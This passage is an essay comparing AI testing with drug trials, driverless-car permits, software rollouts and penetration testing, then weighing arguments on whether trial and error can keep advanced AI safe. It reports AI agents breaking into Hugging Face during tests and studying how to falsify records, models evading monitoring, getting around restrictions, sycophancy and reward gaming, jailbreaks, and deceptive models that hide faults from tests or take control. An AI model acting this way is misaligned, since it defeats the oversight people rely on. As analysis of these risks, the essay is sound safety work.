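California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The department said that Cruise had shown officials video of the collision but not of the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video in meetings with officials, but that connection problems had interfered and nobody had pointed out the dragging. Cruise's early written reports to the federal road-safety agency also left out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the agency a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false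 report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Cruise needed a permit, and the state could suspend it for an unreasonable risk to the public or for misrepresenting safety information, without proving that Cruise's cars crashed more often than human drivers. In most places, an AI developer doesn't need permission to operate, so it couldn't lose that permission for leaving a serious finding out of a system card. The EU's AI Office has powers comparable to the state's, but it depends heavily on what developers tell it.

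Reporting rules also gave the federal agency something to check. If reporting the crash had been voluntary, Cruise could have described only the first impact without breaking a rule.

### Three ways to test software

Volunteers in a beta test know that the program may fail, and they can usually go back to the previous version. But they tend to be more interested and more skilled than the average customer.

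In a gradual rollout, the company sends a finished update to a small share of users, often without telling them. It compares their crash rates or other results with everyone else's, then widens the release or reverses it. If 1 percent of 100 million users get the update, a failure that affects one user in 10,000 will affect about 100 people. An equally rare side effect would probably not appear in a Phase 3 drug trial with 3,000 patients. But the company detects only the problems it measures, and crashes are much easier to measure than bad advice.

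In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike skipped this step and sent a faulty update to all its Windows customers at once, crashing about 8.5 million computers. It withdrew the update in little more than an hour, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand. The staged release of AI models follows the same principle as a gradual rollout, although the stages often depend on who the users are as well as how many there are.

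A penetration test is an authorized break-in. The owner and the testers agree on rules of engagement, such as which systems the testers may attack. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teams should do the same. It cites a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming, none of which reported a planning stage before the attack. Some teams may have planned without reporting it, but the 2026 break-ins during AI tests made the need for agreed rules more obvious.

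The software industry relies heavily on finding flaws after release. Deckard suggests that bug bounties and rules for reporting vulnerabilities may have become so important because companies did less testing before they sold their products. Governments tried the alternative of setting security standards and testing systems against them. Baker, in a case study in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, calls the result "at best a partial success" after sixty years. So a country that requires standard tests for AI models can't assume that models that pass will resist attacks.

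### Why a repaired model can fail again

Suppose a program reserves space for a 64-character name but never checks the length. An attacker enters a longer name, and the extra characters overwrite part of the program's memory. The programmer adds a check that rejects any name over 64 characters. A tester can repeat the attack, then read the code to make sure that every name passes through the check, in which case no name can exploit that flaw.

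A language model's behavior comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, so a developer can't fix a flaw by repairing a line of code. When a developer trains the model on a successful jailbreak paired with a better answer, the model may learn to refuse the dangerous request, or it may learn only to recognize the wording of that attack. Testers can try paraphrases and translations, but not all of them, and nobody can yet interpret the numbers well enough to rule out that an untested version would work. This is why adaptive attackers defeated most of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested.

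Sinha and colleagues note that programmers often fix software vulnerabilities with small code changes, whereas many well-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix. For more than a decade, researchers have studied altered images that fool image classifiers, but they have made little progress in defending against them. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend recording each such weakness as a class of vulnerability and each working attack as a separate case, so fixing one case would not count as fixing the class.

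Flaws in ordinary software and hardware can also be hard to fix. The first patch for Log4Shell in December 2021 was incomplete, and the maintainers had to release another within days. Some flaws have no general fix. Sinha and colleagues give the example of Spectre, a weakness in the design of modern processors. Engineers deal with Spectre much as AI developers deal with jailbreaks, by patching known attacks, adding barriers that make new ones harder to carry out, and not relying on any single defense.

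AI products also contain ordinary software, which developers can repair with more confidence. The error that let 128 extra tokens past one of Anthropic's classifiers was an ordinary software bug. It is also much easier to confirm that an agent has no password for the user's bank account than to confirm that no email could cause the agent to misuse one. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend designing systems that stay safe even when the model inside them fails.

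### Where the comparisons break down

Regulators approve a drug for a stated disease, dose and form, and California's permits limit where a driverless car may operate. A general-purpose AI model has no such limits. It may write poems, debug code and answer questions about chest pain, so its developer can't run a trial for every use.

Microsoft's summary therefore finds genome editing and nanoscience more instructive. Both are general-purpose technologies, and experts in these fields find it hard to set a risk threshold until they know the technology's intended use. They favor flexible rules for each application. This approach makes sense for an AI system that reads X-rays. It also moves much of the testing from the companies that build models to those that apply them, which suits a large developer such as Microsoft. But it does little about people who want a model's help to make a weapon,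 because they won't submit their plans for review.

The second difference is that AI models have intelligent adversaries. Heart disease doesn't adapt to a drug trial's results, and few pedestrians try to make a car crash, so drug trials and road tests are a fairly good guide to future results under similar conditions. But someone can publish a jailbreak and raise an AI model's failure rate overnight. Penetration testing is the closest comparison here, because its testers imitate attackers who adapt.

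Developers also replace AI models much faster than drug companies replace drugs. A drug remains the same substance for decades, so a four-year trial can be worthwhile. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Fable 5 in June. A one-year Phase 3 trial of Opus 4.5 would have ended after Fable 5 was in use. Waymo has a milder version of this problem, because its software changes while its cars accumulate miles.

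Requiring a full trial of every version could also do harm by keeping a flawed version in use longer. Timo Minssen, a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, says in the Microsoft series that rigid requirements for medical devices can discourage small improvements and so put patients at risk. He still considers strict tests appropriate for high-risk devices, such as implants. AI developers could similarly run short tests on each update and longer studies on effects likely to persist from one model to the next.

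AI testers have one advantage over people who test drugs, cars and other software. They can copy a model, attack it a million times in an afternoon, and restart it from any point in a conversation. If the test stays contained, no patient or pedestrian gets hurt. This makes it harder to justify leaving the public to discover failures that an easy test could have found.

### Whether the public agreed to be testers

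People who join a drug trial learn about its risks first and can leave. The FDA can stop a trial if the information for volunteers is misleading. Road tests also put people at risk who have not volunteered, such as the woman whom the Cruise car dragged.

Users of a new AI model fall somewhere between the two. They choose to use it and accept the company's terms, but general terms don't describe what a particular update might do to them. OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update on a small share of users to see which version they preferred. A drug company could not treat a patient's decision to visit a clinic as consent to an experimental drug. Other people, such as the staff of Hugging Face or anyone whose emails a hijacked agent exposes, can be affected without choosing to use the model.

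OpenAI replies, as part of its case for iterative deployment, that early access gives people a say. This argument has some merit, because developers who kept their models private until they considered them finished would make even more of the decisions themselves. Delay also harms the people a product would help, which is one of Carpenter's concerns about slow drug approval. And a developer can't get individual consent from everyone a widely used technology might affect.

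Societies often deal with this by having a public body decide for everyone. In August 2023, California's utilities commission heard hours of public comment on whether Cruise and Waymo could run paid driverless taxis in San Francisco at all hours. The commission approved the plan by three votes to one over city officials' objections, but opponents had been able to argue their case to a body with the power to refuse. Less than three months later, another state agency took Cruise's cars off the road.

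Users of AI models influence them mostly by rating responses, complaining or switching to another product. The company decides what to do with this feedback, and bystanders don't have the option of switching. Feedback can even work against the users who give it, as thumbs-up ratings probably did when they helped make GPT-4o more flattering. Nobody had asked those users whether they wanted their approval used that way.

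## Whether trial and error can be relied on for more capable AI

Society recovered from Vioxx, the Cruise accident and the CrowdStrike crash, and learned from all three. Political scientists debated how far to rely on such learning decades before developers had to decide how far to rely on it for advanced AI.

### Errors that a society can survive

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, used the term "trial without error" for the rule that nobody may try anything new without first guaranteeing that it will do no harm. His letter *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), written days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, argued that people who follow this rule cannot do anything new. The steam engine would have failed such a test. The first versions of a technology are rarely reliable, and people make later versions safer by finding the faults, so fewer trials leave more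 faults uncorrected.

Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) develops this into a theory with two strategies. Under anticipation, a central authority tries to prevent harm. Under resilience, many people try things independently, and society recovers and learns from the failures. In a review of the book, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Short (1990) explains that Wildavsky preferred resilience unless people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it. In an article for Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky add that resilience needs less foresight but more general resources, such as knowledge, wealth and organizational capacity, which people can use against problems nobody predicted.

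Trial and error works well for many AI failures. Microsoft did not foresee how Bing would behave in long chats, but it noticed the problem and limited it within days. If a developer had to prove in advance that no jailbreak would ever work, it could not release anything.

The theory has more trouble with errors too large to survive. Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but his exception depended more on knowledge than on size. In Social Thought's interview *Aaron Wildavsky*, he supported prevention when people know what will happen, how and when, and have a remedy no worse than the harm. He also favored releasing genetically engineered organisms, although critics warned that a very unlikely failure could be bad. An earlier essay, Wildavsky and Weiner's *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), comes closer to an exception based on size. It describes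 a society that believes the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe, and so would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover".

Someone has to survive an error to learn from it, so the theory needs this exception whether or not Wildavsky would have welcomed it. Suppose a kind of trial benefits a society 99 percent of the time and destroys it 1 percent of the time. A single trial might look worthwhile, but the society has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 of them. Wildavsky's own "rule of sacrifice" holds that a system stays stable because its parts take risks and some of them fail. A chatbot company can be one of those parts, but an AI system that could stop everyone else from correcting it could not.

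Short raises two other problems. Backups protect a system only if they fail independently, which is doubtful when thousands of companies depend on copies of one model. Wildavsky cited rising life expectancy as evidence that trial and error works, but people discovered many hazards through public health monitoring, which governments set up partly in anticipation of harm.

### Making errors affordable

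In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. They admitted that the country might just have been lucky, but their study of five technologies found more sensible regulation than they had expected. Trial and error alone was too dangerous for these technologies because an error could affect everyone, be irreversible, or take decades to notice. Persuasive evidence that the pesticide DDT was harmful took about 25 years to accumulate. More than 60,000 chemicals were in commercial use, so there were also too many possible errors to watch for.

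The best regulators combined five strategies: they protected against the worst outcomes, erred on the side of caution, tested deliberately, learned from experience, and set priorities. Woodhouse later called this approach "intelligent trial and error". The clearest example is the regulation of recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice one organism's genes into another. In the 1970s, people feared this research might start epidemics. The rules banned the riskiest experiments and required containment for the rest, with stricter containment for more dangerous ones. Scientists tested worst-case scenarios, and regulators relaxed the rules as the results came in.

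Designers of early nuclear reactors relied on containment buildings strong enough to withstand the worst credible accident. By the late 1960s, reactors had become so large that regulators could no longer count on containment and had to try to prevent accidents from becoming serious. The main worry about AI safeguards is similarly that those that work for less capable systems will be inadequate for more capable ones.

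Morone and Woodhouse name two conditions for trial and error to work well. The effects of errors must be bearable, and people must get understandable feedback fairly soon. For AI it helps to split the first condition into two, the size of an error and whether anyone can reverse it. A fourth condition is that someone responds to the feedback. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues more generally that a society needs the legal, political and managerial capacity to act on a risk as well as knowledge of it.

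| Condition | What can defeat it | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| The error is visible | Long delays, hidden faults, or several possible causes | Test deliberately, run several trials at once, use comparison groups |
| The damage is bounded | One error reaches everyone | Contain the trial, start small, assume the worst |
| The error is correctable | The damage or the release is permanent | Put off irreversible steps until more is known |
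| Someone acts on it | Those in charge miss the warning or lack authority | Decide in advance who must stop the trial, and make the developer prove safety |

When a condition for trial and error is not met, Morone and Woodhouse advise changing the situation so that the method can work again, instead of replacing it with analysis. During the Second World War, for example, the makers of the atomic bomb could not wait to see whether one method of enriching uranium would succeed, so they tried several at once. Pilots cannot learn from fatal mistakes, so they practice emergencies in simulators.

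AI developers use trial and error when they test models in isolated environments, but the isolation has to hold. OpenAI's staff noticed its agents' misconduct two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, when it was still fairly easy to correct, but let the test continue. Trial and error can therefore fail even with ordinary faults if nobody acts on them.

### Problems that stay hidden

John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), thinks trial and error will fail where it matters most. His *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) argues that humanity will probably survive if people can see the problems with AI and keep correcting them. He concludes that AI kills everyone mostly in worlds where this process breaks down, so safety researchers should concentrate on those worlds.

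This argument is about where to direct research, and it doesn't show that the loop is likely to fail. It is also rather optimistic about worlds where the loop could work, because people who can correct a problem may still be too hurried or too confident to do it.

Wentworth names two familiar ways for the loop to fail: a sudden jump in capability, and a model that behaves well to deceive its testers. He considers other failures more robust, including one in which people train a model until they no longer notice its problems. He compares this to a software executive who rewards programmers when fewer error messages appear on a dashboard. The programmers remove the messages, the software fails silently, and customers are no better off. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the highly rated ones, could have the same effect. It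 fixes some faults but also favors any that the raters systematically overlook.

GPT-4o's sycophancy is a real example of this. Users' approval helped train the model to be sycophantic and then made its test results look good. Training can remove the visible faults and leave the others, much as spraying pesticide kills the vulnerable insects and leaves the resistant ones to breed. Morone and Woodhouse report that houseflies in Sweden became resistant to DDT within two years of its introduction, and that frequent spraying speeds up resistance.

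Developers can reduce this danger by keeping some tests out of training and by using attackers who adapt to each fix. If training removes a fault only on the tests it used, the other tests should still expose it. But these methods work only if at least one test could detect the fault.

In other cases people don't know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the home. The generator works as promised, but nobody asks whether someone could turn it into a bomb. An AI could suggest the right questions, but its users may not know enough to judge its advice. A medieval lord who had never heard of gunpowder would have trouble deciding between an adviser who said a strange powder would explode and one who said it was harmless.

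Wentworth's historical example is leaded gasoline, whose harm became clear only after decades of large-scale use, though society eventually corrected the error. In Morone and Woodhouse's history of pesticides, long delays also slowed learning but did not prevent it. Slow feedback therefore makes trial and error fail only if the damage becomes irreversible before people understand it, and Wentworth's example does not show that AI will cause that kind of damage.

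His last argument comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI. Someone can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it is easy to see whether he does. Learning to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for her is much harder this way, because nobody can directly observe whether he decided well. If the AI has become good at persuasion, Bob's satisfaction with his decision is weak evidence that it was a good one. This objection is more damaging than the one about delay, because waiting longer doesn't necessarily produce better feedback.

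### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the starkest version of the argument in his 2022 essay AGI Ruin. He claims that people must align AI correctly on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if misaligned. The claim rests on several premises, some better supported than others.

One concern is that an AI system could become capable of permanently taking control from people. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI agents can defeat particular controls in ways their owners did not foresee. But people then shut the agents down, so the break-in is much weaker evidence that AI agents could defeat every person and system opposing them at once.

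Yudkowsky also assumes that no test can fully reproduce the situation in which an AI could take control. An AI that wants control but is still too weak to take it has a good reason to behave well, because people would correct it after a failed attempt. Its good behavior is therefore little evidence of what it would do once it could succeed. Testers can stage a false opportunity, but the model has to believe the opportunity is real for the test to work. Replaying old conversations makes a test harder to recognize, but none of those conversations contains a real opportunity to take over the world, which is the situation that worries Yudkowsky most.

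The remaining premise is that methods that work on weaker models may fail on the critical one. Reactor containment is a precedent for this, but many engineering methods carry over to larger machines. If all the premises are true, the first critical system has to work, but its builders may still have useful experience to start from.

### Three replies

Replying to Yudkowsky in June 2022, Christiano agreed that there would be no second chance after a failed critical try, but disagreed that people could learn little beforehand. He argued that researchers can create small examples of alignment failures, try out remedies, and set standards for understanding a model's internal workings that they cannot yet meet. In his view, this makes alignment more like ordinary research and development, with many experiments before the dangerous one. He also conceded that researchers could leave this work unfinished,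 and that it is not clear which small examples resemble the final problem, so a company could go ahead without having solved it.

Anthropic's attempts to suppress a model's awareness of being tested are the kind of research he had in mind. An experiment on a weaker model can be useful even if its result doesn't apply directly to a stronger one, because researchers also learn which methods mislead them.

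OpenAI replies that progress is continuous enough for each system to prepare developers for the next, which is also the assumption behind its iterative deployment. Mowshowitz thinks this assumption is far too strong. He lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and Deep Research as plausible examples of past jumps that made new uses possible, and he expects the most important jumps to come later. A single increase in capability could defeat the existing safeguards and make their failure much more dangerous. He thinks developers who wait for harm before responding to exponential growth will inevitably respond too late.

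Past jumps in AI capability are only moderate evidence about whether trial and error will work for more capable AI. They changed what people could do with AI, but developers had time to adapt their safeguards afterward. However, no past model could have prevented its developer from adapting.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold the view closest to Wildavsky's. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes inventing an AI method from building products with it and adopting those products across society. A new model may appear suddenly, but hospitals, governments and companies need years or decades to reorganize around it, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so people have time to notice failures and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that safeguards inside a model can prevent most misuse, because whether a request is harmful often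 depends on information the model doesn't have. They would strengthen the defenses of systems an attacker might target, so that society can withstand a failure whichever model causes it.

This reply is strong for risks that grow with adoption, such as bad medical advice or dependence on one supplier. It also explains why a very capable model doesn't automatically have much power, since people decide what it can access. But adoption can be much faster inside an AI company than in a hospital, as Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research shows. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a test, so the break-in didn't depend on customers adopting them.

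Project Glasswing is an early test of the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor favor. Its partners found software flaws faster than people could check and fix them. More resilient institutions might have coped better, but the delay also shows that resilience depends on how quickly people can fix problems they already know about.

### A careful attempt

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, an October 2025 reply to Wentworth, Max Harms imagines trial and error under nearly ideal conditions. He starts with an AI about as capable as a team of a thousand brilliant people. It is partly corrigible, meaning it mostly accepts correction and shutdown. Its developers can read its reasoning and employ specialists to examine its internal workings. They also have excellent security and set traps to catch misbehavior. But its training still contains mistakes, so it might behave badly in an unfamiliar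 situation. Harms asks whether the developers could keep correcting it until it was fully corrigible.

Max Harms considers the attempt reckless and expects it to fail, but he doesn't think anyone can know that it would. He groups Wentworth's problems into three threats and gives each a rough chance of ruining the project: 25 percent for sudden jumps in capability, 50 percent for deception and hidden problems, and 70 percent for confusion about the goal. If the threats are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

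0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11 percent

He describes the figures as thinking aloud, and they are best read that way. The result also depends on assuming that the threats are independent. If they tended to occur together, the same estimates would allow up to a 30 percent chance of success. Even that would be terribly low for a project that could end in disaster, so the more hopeful side in this exchange is not recommending the attempt.

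The two disagree most about what behavior can reveal. Max Harms compares the AI to an algebra student. A teacher can't see understanding, but can set harder problems, leave the room and ask for essays, and each success is more evidence that the student understands. Harms admits that motives are harder to test than abilities, but he argues that someone can learn what a beaver wants by playing the sound of running water through a loudspeaker and watching the beaver build a dam over it.

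Unlike the beaver, though, an AI may know that it is in an experiment. In his answer, Wentworth objects more broadly that training on outputs rewards an AI for appearing to search its own mind for faults, and that faking the search may be easier than doing it. He also thinks that indirect measurement usually fails in practice, because people misunderstand how what they can observe relates to what they care about. Fields that can't escape this problem mostly stop progressing or fake their progress. Markets sometimes offer a way out, if enough customers can recognize a bad product.

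Anthropic's two assessments of its 2026 hacking incidents partly support both views. The company first misread the transcripts, as Wentworth would expect. But it corrected the mistake through further indirect measurement, rerunning a model with edited evidence, so his claim that such measurement basically doesn't work is too strong.

### What the disagreement depends on

Much of the dispute is about facts that researchers can investigate, such as whether lessons from weaker models carry over to more capable ones. They carry over in part between successive models from one company. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation usually predicted the direction of large changes in behavior, but it was far off on calculator hacking. Experience with earlier models also had not prepared OpenAI for how persistently its long-running model got around restrictions, although the company could still adapt its general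 method of monitoring and retesting. These surprises came from steps that were small compared with the change Yudkowsky has in mind.

Whether a capable model could hide its faults matters even more, because it determines how much a clean result is worth. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous fault, and a test detects 90 percent of such faults when the model isn't hiding them. After one clean test, the chance of a fault falls to about 1 percent, and ten independent clean tests make it negligible. Now suppose that half of all faulty models would successfully hide the fault from every test. One clean test reduces the chance only to about 6 percent, and no number of further clean tests can bring it below

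0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 5.3 percent

To get below that, testers would need a different kind of evidence, such as a reliable way to read the model's internal activity.

Models already have some ability to evade monitoring, as GPT-6 Astra showed when OpenAI told it to do so. There is less evidence that models do this for their own purposes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly wrote openly about their plans, though some also studied how to falsify their records. This evidence may be skewed, because researchers would find it easier to document models that are bad at hiding.

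The two sides also disagree about how fast capability will rise. Continuous progress can still be fast. If a dangerous ability doubles every six months and correcting a fault takes a year, the ability will be four times as great when the correction is ready. Whether trial and error works therefore depends on how much the models change during one round of correction. OpenAI's argument holds only if that change is small, while Narayanan and Kapoor's holds only if adoption remains slow enough for repairs to keep up.

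Developers partly control this speed. They can delay the next model until they understand the current one, as OpenAI did when it paused its long-running model, and regulators can require them to show they are ready. This is what Morone and Woodhouse mean by creating the conditions for trial and error. It is harder when a competitor will go ahead anyway, and a pause helps only if the developer can still detect the fault and stop the system.
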